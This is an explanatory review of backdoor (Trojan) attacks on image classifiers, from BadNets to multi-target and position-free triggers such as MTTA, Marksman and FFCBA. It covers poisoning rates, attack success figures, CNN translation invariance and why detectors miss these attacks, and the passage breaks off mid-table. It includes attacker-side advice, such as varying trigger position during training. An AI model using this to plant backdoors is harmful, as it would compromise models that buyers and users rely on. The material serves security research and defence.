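# Backdoors in image classifiers that target several classes and work from any position, and why detectors miss them

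## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and how do people look for one?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one number for each possible class. A classifier of handwritten digits returns ten numbers, and one built on the large ImageNet-1K collection returns a thousand. The numbers add up to one, so people read them as probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the classifier's answer. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute these numbers through long chains of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the answers on a large set of labelled images come close to the labels. Nobody specifies which features of a picture should count, so the weights can come to reflect any pattern in the training images that helps to predict the labels, including one that somebody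 added deliberately.

A backdoor, which many papers call a Trojan, is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger makes the model output a class the attacker chose (the target class) instead of the picture's true class (the source class). On pictures without the trigger, the model classifies about as well as one with no backdoor.

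An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, changing the weights directly, or building the backdoor into the architecture, for instance through a malicious activation function. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), which closes a multi-year programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, distinguishes these methods. Data poisoning is the most common in the attack literature, and the best-known example used it.

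### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were the first to show a backdoor in an image classifier, in *BadNets*. They began with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so that none of them would set off the backdoor by accident. Then they added copies of some training images to the training set, with the trigger and a false label, and trained the network again.

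They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of source and target digits. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried the single-pixel trigger. On clean images, the error was at most 0.17% higher than the honest network's, and in some cases it was slightly lower. The attack still worked when images with the trigger made up only 10% of the training data.

Gu and colleagues moved from digits to American traffic signs, where a backdoor could do harm. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. The networks labelled between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for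 the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three with one. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was only 76.3% in the network with the bomb trigger, compared with 88.3% in the network without a backdoor. A buyer who checked that class separately, and who knew what accuracy to expect without a backdoor, might have become suspicious.

To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies the picture and one that only recognises the trigger, with a final step that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the customer has fixed the architecture, but can train the existing weights to do both jobs. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual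 features) that became active only when the trigger was present.

Those neurons kept some of their effect when the network was reused. A backdoored network trained on American signs, with its later layers retrained on Swedish signs, scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still caused more mistakes, but it no longer forced one chosen answer.

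### The trigger as a formula

Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, write down exactly what it means to put a patch on a picture. Let x be the image and Δ the trigger, a small square with pixel values of its own, and let the top left corner of the square lie at position (a, b). The altered image x′ is then

x′(i, j) = (1 − α) · x(i, j) + α · Δ(i − a, j − b) for pixels under the patch,

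x′(i, j) = x(i, j) for all other pixels.

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how strongly the patch covers the image. Suppose an image pixel has brightness 200 and the trigger pixel over it has brightness 40. With α = 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160, a faint tint. With α = 1, the result is 40, and the trigger completely hides the image pixel. Harikumar and colleagues describe their own triggers as having a "transparency of 1.0", which by their formula means fully opaque. The single-pixel trigger in BadNets is the simplest case, with a patch one pixel wide, α = 1 and a fixed position (a, b).

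A trigger can be a patch, a pattern blended faintly into the picture, a slight geometric warp, or a natural attribute such as a pair of glasses (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). Patches matter most here because a person can print one and stick it on an object.

### Who attacks, who defends, and what each can see

An attacker may supply the data or the model, and the one who supplies the data is weaker. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes an attacker who can change a dataset at will before releasing it but knows nothing about the network the defender will train on it. The defender has no images beyond that dataset. In *SCR* (2026), the attacker contributes only some of the images, and the defender also has a small set of trusted, correctly labelled images to compare suspicious ones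 with.

A model supplier has almost full control over the model. In the outsourcing case that Gu and colleagues describe, a customer sends an architecture and training data to a hired trainer and gets weights back. The trainer can add images, change the training settings or set weights by hand, but cannot access the customer's private validation set, the labelled images held back for testing.

The supplier may not be the person who trained the model. Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of trained networks, and found 22 entries without a checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is the original. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 user comments on it mentioned the mismatch.

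The buyer, then, ends up with a file of weights of uncertain origin, or with less than that. Reese and colleagues explain that the IARPA programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations get them from outside and have little or no view of the training data. What a buyer can do depends on access:

- Harikumar and colleagues give the defender the model and a sufficient supply of clean images.
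- *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) gives the defender no images at all, only the chance to query the model's head, the last part of the network, which turns extracted features into class scores.
- *ArcGen* (2025) covers a customer who can send in pictures and read off the class probabilities, and who knows roughly what kind of data the model learned from.

Full access to a model is usually called white-box, query-only access black-box, and anything in between grey-box. A detection result means little unless the reader knows which of these it assumes, because a method that needs the model's weights can't help a customer who can only query the model through a web service.

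### Why accuracy tests miss it

The customer in the outsourcing case accepts the model if its accuracy on the validation set reaches an agreed level. But the validation images don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor stays inactive during the test. A larger validation set would only give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on images without the trigger, which the backdoor hardly changes.

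NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes backdoors from availability poisoning, in which the attacker wants to ruin the model as a whole. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance figures because it degrades the model across the board. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the output on only a small set of inputs. The attacker has a reason to keep that set small, since customers would reject a model with visibly poor accuracy.

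Trying out triggers at random is hopeless because there are too many possibilities. A colour patch of 8 × 8 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colour channels, can take about 10^462 forms, not counting its position in the image. A network may also respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger, which improves the odds, but not enough to make guessing practical. Methods that look for triggers therefore use optimisation.

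### Measuring attacks and detectors

If an attacker alters 500 of a classifier's 10,000 training images, the poisoning rate, or the altered share of the training data, is 5%. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that 1% and 5% were the most common poisoning rates.

The finished model classifies 940 of 1,000 untouched test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then puts the trigger on the 900 test images whose true class is not the target, and the model assigns 882 of them to the target class, an attack success rate of 98%. Leaving out the 100 images that already belong to the target class makes sense. Abbasi and colleagues define the rate over the whole test set, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10% here.

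Detectors need other measures. Say that a buyer runs a detector on 20 models, ten of which have a backdoor. It flags eight of those ten, and also three of the clean models. The three clean models are false positives and the two backdoored models it missed are false negatives. The F1 score puts both kinds of error into one figure:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false positives + false negatives) = 16 / (16 + 3 + 2) ≈ 0.76.

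A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and one that finds no backdoors scores 0. F1 doesn't count clean models that the detector correctly passes, so a useless detector that flags all 20 models still scores 20/30, or 0.67. The problem gets worse when researchers count classes instead of models and many classes are targets. If seven of a model's ten classes are targets, flagging all ten scores 14/17, or 0.82. An F1 score therefore needs the false positive rate next to it (here three clean models out of ten, or 30%).

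A low attack success rate after a defence can mislead, because the trigger also stops working if the defence ruins the model's ability to classify images at all. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defences published at AI conferences report the attack success rate, but only 48% report clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures are about 80% and 39%. In their own experiments on ImageNet-1K, several defences reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero.

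### Four kinds of defence

Some defences inspect the finished model. One kind looks for unusual statistics in the weights. Another, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to search for a small pattern that makes the model output a given class. Neural Cleanse (2019) is the standard example of trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, though it takes a lot of computing. Analysing weight statistics takes less computing but is much less effective on large models.

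Other defences leave the model unchanged and check incoming images. STRIP, for example, blends each new image with others and treats it as suspicious if the model's answer barely changes.

To repair a model, people try to remove the backdoor by training it further on clean images or by cutting out neurons that seem to respond only to the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem.

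In filtering, the defender discards suspicious images before training, or changes the training procedure so that the model does not learn to link the trigger to the label. Only someone who holds the data and runs the training can do this, so the buyer of a finished model cannot. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training.

BadNets is also among the attacks researchers use most often to test all these defences, usually with one trigger, one position and one target class. Harikumar and colleagues argue that detectors such as Neural Cleanse work well under those conditions. A single target class gives the defender one class that should look different from the rest, and a fixed position means the same few pixels matter in every picture with the trigger.

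Published work often assumes a fixed trigger position and a single target class. In an earlier *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tabulated the settings of published attacks. Of the six papers with a stated trigger position, five used fixed places such as a corner or the centre, and one used random locations. *SCR* (2026) still considers only one target class, and *IU* (2026), which presents an attack on many classes, notes that existing detection methods are not optimised for that case. But an attacker can train one model to respond to several triggers, each with its own target class, and can vary their positions in the image. Harikumar and colleagues did both in their Multi-Target Trojan Attack (MTTA).

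## How can one classifier carry backdoors to several classes?

A backdoor with several target classes needs a way to select which class the classifier outputs, whereas a backdoor with one target only needs a trigger to activate it. In published attacks, the selected class depends on the trigger's pattern, its position in the picture, or the picture's true class. Some newer attacks instead use a second neural network to generate a new trigger for whichever class the attacker wants.

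Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a cat and one of a ship. Without a trigger, a classifier for these ten classes labels both correctly.

### Each class has its own trigger

The most obvious way to target ten classes is to plant ten ordinary backdoors. The attacker picks ten small patches, say of different colours, and trains the classifier to link each colour to a different class. The classifier then labels a cat or a ship with the red patch as a truck, and a cat with the blue patch as a frog.

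If Δ_c stands for the trigger of class c, the classifier f has to satisfy

f(x with Δ_c) = c, for every picture x and every target class c.

The pattern alone determines the target class, whatever the picture shows. The classifier has to learn ten separate links, each from one pattern to one class, without confusing the patterns. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) regard such an attack as essentially several single-target backdoors in one model. Harikumar and colleagues' MTTA also uses this design.

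Xue and colleagues published an early example, One-to-N, in 2020. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes its triggers as small squares in the bottom right corner that differ only in how strongly they change the pixels. In the ten-class example, a faint square might make the classifier output "frog" and a strong one "truck". Because the classifier has to tell these strengths apart, only a few can be used. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) puts the limit at four target classes.

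It is hard to tell from later papers how well One-to-N works. Hou and colleagues rebuilt it with four targets and measured success rates of 99.6% on MNIST, 87.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They had no access to the original code, so their version may differ from it. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports only 42.0% and 58.4% on CIFAR-10 with two different networks. Those figures are averages over all the labels, though, and the larger number of targets may explain much of the difference.

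Hou and colleagues proposed M-to-N as an improvement. It has N target classes, each with M triggers, and any one of a class's triggers is enough to make the classifier choose that class. If the attacker in the example chooses five target classes with ten triggers each, the classifier has to learn fifty triggers. It then labels a cat with any of the ten truck triggers as a truck. The extra triggers help the attacker because a defender who finds and disables one truck trigger leaves the other nine working.

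The triggers in M-to-N are real pictures of the target class rather than coloured patches. They are turned grey and hidden inside other pictures so faintly that a person can't see them. The reasoning is that a network already learns what trucks look like from its ordinary training images, so a hidden truck gives it less to learn than an arbitrary pattern would as the trigger for the truck class. With five targets and ten triggers each, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images with one network and 99.8% with another. The lowest success rate on CIFAR-10 in any setting was 93.6%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within about one percentage point of that of a network without the backdoor. M-to-N tested at most five targets, so the results don't show whether the method would work for every class in a large collection.

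### The position selects the class

An attacker can also use the same kind of patch for every class and select the target class by where the patch is placed in the image. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) introduced two such techniques, Random Backdoor and the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN).

An attacker can divide the picture into ten regions, five along the top and five along the bottom, and assign each class one region. The classifier then labels a picture of a cat or a ship as a truck when the patch is in the bottom right region, and as an airplane when the same patch is in the top left region. The patch can move up and down within its region without changing the result.

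Random Backdoor uses a patch of random pixels, drawn anew each time. The classifier has no fixed pattern to memorise, so it has to learn to detect a patch of noise and identify which region it is in. BaN replaces the random draw with a small neural network that produces the patches, but the position still determines the class. Salem and colleagues trained this network together with the classifier so that it would produce patches the classifier recognises easily.

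Salem and colleagues made every class a target and tested on three image collections. The attack success rate was about 100% on all three. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.0% with Random Backdoor and 92.1% with BaN, compared with 92.4% for a network without a backdoor. On MNIST, both techniques reduced it from 99% to 98%. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the networks with backdoors were about two points more accurate than the clean one. Salem and colleagues attribute this to a regularising effect. Training with the triggers may have kept the network from fitting its training images too closely.

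The design's weakness is that each position can serve only one class, so an attacker has to control where the patch appears in the picture to control the predicted class. A location-free trigger should instead give the same prediction wherever the patch appears.

### The true class selects the target

Here the attacker has a single trigger, always the same, and what comes out depends on what the picture really shows. The usual version moves every class on by one. Number the ten classes from 0 (airplane) to 9 (truck) and call the true class y. Then the output for a picture with the trigger is

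G(y) = (y + 1) mod 10.

The classifier labels the cat (3) as a deer (4) and the ship (8) as a truck (9). It labels a truck, the last class in the list, as an airplane (0), the first. Every source class has a different target, so the attack is all-to-all.

In the more general all-to-X attack, the attacker divides the source classes into X groups and gives each group one target class. With X = 3, the trigger might make the classifier label airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats as horses; deer, dogs and frogs as airplanes; and horses, ships and trucks as cats. With X = 1, all source classes share one target, so the attack is all-to-one.

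This is harder for the classifier than linking a patch to a class, because the patch alone no longer determines the answer. As Wang and colleagues explain, the classifier has to recognise which group the picture belongs to and then give that group's target. If it takes a cat for a dog, the all-to-all trigger will probably produce a frog instead of a deer. In their experiments, the network trained without a backdoor classified 91.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an all-to-all attack on the same kind of network is unlikely to succeed much more often than that. Grouping makes some mistakes harmless to the attack. In the three-group example, the classifier can take a dog for a frog and still give the right target, because both end up as airplanes.

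Wang and colleagues' comparison of triggers supports this account. In a five-target attack, they found that small patches worked better than patterns blended over the whole picture. The backdoor relies on the features that reveal the true class, and a blended pattern disturbs those features, while a patch in a corner leaves most of them intact.

### A choice of error

In the BadNets traffic-sign experiment, the attacker could only make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. With a separate trigger for each class, or a trigger whose position determines the class, the attacker can choose a different error each time they use the backdoor. This helps an attacker who plants the backdoor long before knowing which error they will want.

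Hou and colleagues describe a company where face recognition controls the doors and each manager has a private office. An intruder with a single-target backdoor can pass for one manager and enter one office. If the backdoor has a target class for every manager, the intruder can enter every office by changing the trigger. Yin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that plans its route from roadside signs. An attacker who controls how the car reads each sign could choose its route. Both groups ran their experiments on standard image collections and did not stage these scenarios.

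All-to-all attacks give the attacker no such choice, even though they have the largest possible number of target classes. Doan and colleagues point out that each picture still has only one possible wrong answer, fixed during training. The cat can only become a deer, and an attacker who wants a truck has to start from a ship. The number of target classes is therefore a poor measure of the attacker's control. All-to-X attacks are attractive instead because defences designed for one target class work poorly against them.

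### Triggers made to order

A trigger generator is a neural network that takes a target class as its input and returns a trigger for that class. Some generators take the picture as well and fit the trigger to it. If T(c, x) is picture x with a trigger for class c, the condition is

f(T(c, x)) = c, for every class c and every picture x.

This condition looks like the one for separate triggers and gives the attacker the same freedom, but T need not return the same pattern twice. The classifier therefore has to learn what all the triggers for trucks have in common, and the attacker has to keep the generator secret instead of a list of patches.

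Salem and colleagues built the first of these, the conditional Backdoor Generating Network (c-BaN), to remove the rule that each position belongs to one class. The generator receives the target class as input, so the pattern now indicates the class, as the position did before. Patches for truck and frog can therefore appear in the same place. The attack again succeeded close to 100% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 92% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on MNIST.

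Marksman, the attack by Doan and colleagues, spreads its trigger over the whole picture. The generator that makes the trigger may change each pixel only slightly, and in the examples they show, the altered pictures look the same as the originals. They trained the generator and the classifier together on four datasets, the largest being Tiny ImageNet with 200 classes. When 10% of the training data carried triggers, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on all four datasets and reduced accuracy on clean pictures by at most one percentage point.

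Marksman is designed for an attacker who controls the training. When Doan and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images poisoned by its generator, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, found that Marksman succeeded on only 0.9% of CIFAR-10 images with no control over training and a poisoning rate of 1%. The poisoning rate may explain the difference, since the main experiments with Marksman used 10% and 50%.

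Huang and colleagues wanted an attack for someone who can only supply data. They sort triggers by their effect on a classifier without a backdoor:

- A positive trigger already pushes the classifier's answer towards the target class.
- A neutral trigger, such as a checkerboard patch in a corner, has no effect on it.
- A negative trigger pushes the answer away from the target.

Most earlier attacks used neutral triggers. Positive triggers should be easier to plant, because the poisoned data only has to strengthen a tendency the classifier would have anyway. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attack using positive triggers succeeded on 98.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 85.5% of GTSRB images, with clean accuracy practically unchanged. On Tiny ImageNet, it succeeded on only 22.2% of images.

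Only part of that success is due to the backdoor. Small, calculated changes to a picture can mislead even a classifier without a backdoor. Pictures changed this way are called adversarial examples, and positive triggers are adversarial examples that the attacker also puts into the training data. Huang and colleagues measured how much this poisoning adds. Depending on the network used to make them, the triggers fooled a classifier without a backdoor between 41% and 76% of the time, and a classifier with one between 82% and 97% of the time. The poisoning added 34 points on average, which is a large effect, but the headline rate of 98.5% overstates what the backdoor contributes. Marksman's triggers, by comparison, fooled a classifier without a backdoor less than 1% of the time.

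In most multi-class attacks, the poisoned training images have false labels, so a person looking through the data may notice a cat labelled as a truck. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct and adds the truck trigger only to pictures of trucks, hoping the classifier will associate the trigger with the class. This usually fails because the classifier can recognize the trucks without the trigger. When Yin and colleagues adapted two strong single-target clean-label attacks to many targets, the attacks' success rates averaged 11% and 15%.

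The FFCBA attack makes every class a target. Its generator produces triggers that imitate the features of the target class and are stronger than the natural features in the picture, so the classifier can't easily ignore them. With correct labels and only 0.4% of the training data altered, FFCBA succeeded more than 99% of the time on three datasets with between 10 and 100 classes, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than two percentage points. On two networks without a backdoor, the triggers worked less than 30% of the time, so most of the effect comes from the poisoning.

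FFCBA has two versions that differ in how much the attacker must know. The faster one needs a practice network that resembles the victim's. When the practice network was a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) and the victim used a vision transformer, a very different architecture, its attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 74.1%. The other version still reached 99.9%.

Huang and colleagues reported a clean-label attack with several targets before Yin and colleagues did. It reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10, although it altered 10% of the data and reached only 39.8% on GTSRB. Yin and colleagues' claim that no earlier work had achieved such an attack is therefore too strong.

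### What extra targets cost

Backdoors succeed less often when they target more classes, and the clearest measurements of this are for all-to-X attacks. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 0.2% and varied only the number of targets. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 0.2% means 100 poisoned images. In an all-to-one attack, the classifier learns a single target from all 100, while in an all-to-all attack it must learn ten targets from about ten images each. Poisoning more images helps a lot. At a rate of 0.5%, the same kind of attack succeeded 81.7% of the time with two targets and 75.9% with ten, so adding targets severely reduces success only when the attacker can alter very few images.

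Earlier attackers matched source classes to targets at random or by the next-class rule. Wang and colleagues showed that choosing the mapping based on class similarity raises attack success on average by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed within half a point of that of a network without backdoors.

When each class has its own patch, the attacker can pay in success or in clean accuracy. Doan and colleagues extended BadNets in this way, with every class a target, as a comparison for Marksman:

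| Collection | Classes | Success, 10% poisoned | Loss of clean accuracy | Success, 50% poisoned | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 29.8% | 1.4 points | 99.6% | 2.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48.7% | 0.7 points | 99.0% | 5.8 points |
| GTSRB | 43 | 37.6% | 3.1 points | 99.3% | 5.1 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 95.1% | 5.2 points |

The patches mostly fail at the lower rate, and with 200 classes they do no better than chance. They work at the higher rate, but they reduce clean accuracy by more than five points on three of the four collections. These results are averages, and success varies widely between classes. At 10% on CIFAR-10, the best patch worked 74% of the time and the worst 36%.

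These figures may understate how well separate patches work. In the same comparison, Huang and colleagues got 94.7% on CIFAR-10 with only 1% of the data poisoned, almost twice the success rate with a tenth as many altered images. They gave each class a different position as well as a different black-and-white block, which could have made the triggers easier to tell apart. Both groups built this attack as a baseline for their own method to beat, so neither had much reason to optimize it. Both found that it works poorly with many classes. In Huang and colleagues' version, success fell to 23.6% on GTSRB and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

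c-BaN was expensive in data. On MNIST, Salem and colleagues needed triggers in 30% of the training images for full success when they trained the generator and the classifier together, and about 10% when they prepared the generator beforehand. They also paid for freedom of placement. In the main experiments, the c-BaN patch could appear at four fixed positions. Eight and sixteen positions worked equally well on CIFAR-10. But when they dropped the list and allowed the patch to be anywhere in the picture, both the success rate and the clean accuracy fell significantly.

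## How can a trigger work anywhere in the image?

If the trigger sits in the same place throughout training, the backdoor often stops working when the trigger moves even a few pixels. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) measured this with a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a black and grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of a quarter of the training images. With the square in that corner, the attack succeeded on 100% of the test images. Moving the square two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, reduced the success rate on the same network to below 50%.

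Mirroring whole test pictures, which moves a trigger from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1% on both networks tested. Mirroring alone doesn't explain the drop, because another attack in the same test used a symmetrical trigger, which looks the same after mirroring, and its success rate didn't fall.

Like most people who train image classifiers, Li and colleagues shifted the training pictures at random by a few pixels, but they did so before adding the trigger. The network therefore learned from cats and ships in slightly different places but from a trigger that was always in the same place, which helps to explain the result. If a victim shifts the pictures after an attacker has poisoned them, the trigger moves too, and the backdoor would probably still work when the trigger is slightly out of place.

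### Why position matters to a convolutional network

Both networks were convolutional, like most classifiers in this literature. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. A filter that responds strongly to the trigger in one place should respond just as strongly to it in another, but this does not guarantee that the whole network's output is the same wherever the trigger appears.

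Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trace this belief partly to a confusion between two properties. Let S be a shift by some number of pixels. A layer g is equivariant if

g(S(x)) = S(g(x)),

which means that its response moves along with the picture. A classifier f is invariant if

f(S(x)) = f(x),

which means that its answer stays the same. Convolution provides the first property, at least away from the edges, and a location-free trigger needs the second. The later layers have to turn one into the other, and they do it imperfectly.

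Downsampling is one reason a network's response to a trigger can change when the trigger moves. Suppose a filter responds to the trigger with a 9 and to everything else with 0, so that one row of its output is 0 0 9 0 0 0. To save computation, the next layer keeps every second value, starting with the first, and gets 0 9 0. If the trigger moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 9 0 0, and the layer keeps 0 0 0, losing the response. If it moves two pixels, the layer keeps 0 0 9, so the response returns. In real networks, responses spread over several pixels, which softens the effect, but the networks also downsample several times. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) gives the example of InceptionResnetV2, whose deep layers keep one value in 60 in each direction. Exact invariance should then hold for only one in 60², or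 3,600, possible shifts.

Networks can also infer position from the edges of the image. A filter at the border extends past the image, and networks usually fill the missing pixels with zeros (zero padding). Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that common networks hold a surprising amount of information about absolute position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) shows that convolutional layers can obtain it from these boundary effects. A square trigger in a corner touches two borders, so the network may learn to recognise the square together with the zeros beside it. If the square moves a few pixels inwards, the zeros are no longer next to it. That would fit what Li and colleagues saw, although they did not test this explanation.

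The role of the final layers is less clear. In older designs these are fully connected, with a separate weight for each feature at each location, so they can learn to respond to a trigger in the bottom right and ignore it elsewhere. Many newer designs first average each feature over the whole picture, which should erase its position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that some position information survives because the network encodes it in its channels, the separate feature maps of a layer. One channel might respond to a feature on the left and another to the same feature on the right, and since each channel is averaged separately, the two remain distinct. But *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) found that fully connected layers reduced a network's sensitivity to shifts even more than the convolutional layers did. Separate weights for each location allow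 a network to use position, but whether it does depends on training.

### What varied placement teaches

*Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compared several networks on an expanded version of MNIST and found that varied training data mattered more for invariance than architecture. Biscione and Bowers tested this over larger distances. They put small objects at one spot on the left of a black canvas, trained seven networks until each recognised at least 95% of them there, and then moved the objects. When trained from scratch, all the networks but DenseNet-121 recognised the objects only at the training spot, and their accuracy fell quickly after a short displacement. Networks pretrained on randomly cropped ImageNet pictures always did better.

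Biscione and Bowers then trained four networks on simple objects scattered over the whole canvas before teaching them objects at the single spot. In most cases, these networks recognised those objects elsewhere far more often than chance. But the single-spot training could undo some of what they had learned. On one collection of 3D objects, accuracy over the whole canvas dropped from at least 95% to 80%, apparently because the networks had learned to ignore the areas that were now always empty.

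For a backdoor, the trigger takes the place of the object. If the square always lies in the bottom right corner, two rules fit the poisoned images equally well:

- a picture with this square is a truck;
- a picture with this square in the bottom right corner is a truck.

If the trigger pattern is in the same position in every poisoned training image, the classifier could learn to respond to the pattern anywhere or only in that position, and no training image distinguishes these two rules. If the position varies from image to image, only the first rule fits, because the pattern is the only thing the poisoned images have in common.

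Li and colleagues showed that a trigger can work in different positions if its position varies during training. They randomly mirrored the poisoned training pictures, shrank them by up to four pixels and filled the gap with black margins of random width, which moved the trigger. They treated the clean training pictures the same way because the black margins could otherwise have become a trigger. The attack then succeeded on 100% of test pictures, with or without mirroring or shrinking by up to four pixels. The ordinary attack succeeded on less than 2% of pictures shrunk by four pixels.

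Shrinking the test pictures by more than four pixels, beyond the range used in training, sharply reduced the attack's success. Shrinking makes the trigger smaller as well as moving it, so position may not be the only cause. Still, the drop fits the view in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) that random crops and shifts lead networks to "memorize invariance" rather than having it built into their design. An attacker who wants the trigger to work everywhere would therefore be wise to vary its position over the whole picture during training.

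Varying the trigger's position can require more poisoned images. In one attack by Li and colleagues, the trigger appeared on a quarter of one class, which is 2.5% of CIFAR-10. When they varied its position, the attack's success rate on unaltered test images fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on one network and from 98.7% to 96.4% on the other. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images.

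Some positions are also harder to learn than others. In their 2023 comparison, Abad and colleagues trained separate networks with the trigger in each of the four corners and in the middle. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, smaller triggers worked less well in the middle, where they overlap the digit or object. On Tiny ImageNet, triggers worked better in the middle and mostly failed in the corners. Abad and colleagues never moved a trigger after training, so these results concern only learning, but they suggest that a good average over all positions could hide positions where the trigger works poorly.

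### Position cannot also select the class

Random Backdoor and BaN assign each trigger position to one target class, so the attacker can't place a trigger freely. A truck trigger that worked anywhere would also have to work in the airplane region, where the same patch already makes the classifier output "airplane". An attacker who wants to choose between several targets and place the trigger anywhere therefore needs patterns that differ by class. A single pattern could work anywhere in an all-to-all backdoor, but the attacker couldn't choose the target.

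c-BaN has such patterns, but it worked well only with a short list of positions, four in the main experiments. Another test by Salem and colleagues also suggests that its tolerance was limited. They added a black margin of four pixels around CIFAR-10 test pictures and cropped them back to the original size at a random place, which shifts everything by up to four pixels. The success rate of c-BaN fell from about 100% to 73.2%, though some crops may have cut off part of a patch near the edge. Including such crops in the training made little difference. That is hard to reconcile with the full recovery that Li and colleagues report. One possible reason is that c-BaN produces a new patch each time, so the classifier has to cope with a changing pattern and a changing position at once.

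### The Multi-Target Trojan Attack

MTTA, the attack by Harikumar and colleagues, gives each target class one fixed pattern. The attacker picks N of the classifier's C classes at random as targets, with N smaller than C, and makes N triggers, one for each. Every trigger is a small square of s × s pixels. In a picture that is H pixels high and W pixels wide, the trained classifier should satisfy

f(x with Δ_c at (a, b)) = c

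for every picture x, every target class c and every position (a, b) with 0 ≤ a ≤ H − s and 0 ≤ b ≤ W − s. The limits on a and b keep the whole patch inside the picture.

A square patch with sides of s pixels can occupy (H − s + 1) × (W − s + 1) positions in an H × W image. CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images are 32 × 32 pixels, so an 8 × 8 patch has 25 × 25 = 625 possible positions and a 4 × 4 patch has 29 × 29 = 841. With seven target classes, the classifier must produce the right output for 7 × 625 = 4,375 combinations of an 8 × 8 patch and a position. By comparison, Salem and colleagues reported full success with at most 16 positions.

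Harikumar and colleagues filled their patches with random pixel values and made them fully opaque. They chose random colours to show that the attack doesn't depend on making the triggers as different from each other as possible. They tested both patch sizes on MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and YouTube Faces, a collection with 1,283 people as its classes:

| Collection | Target classes | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, 4 × 4 | Clean accuracy, 8 × 8 | Attack success, 4 × 4 | Attack success, 8 × 8 |
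|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 of 10 | 99.53% | 98.83% | 99.24% | 99.76% | 99.98% |
| GTSRB | 30 of 43 | 98.85% | 98.84% | 98.76% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
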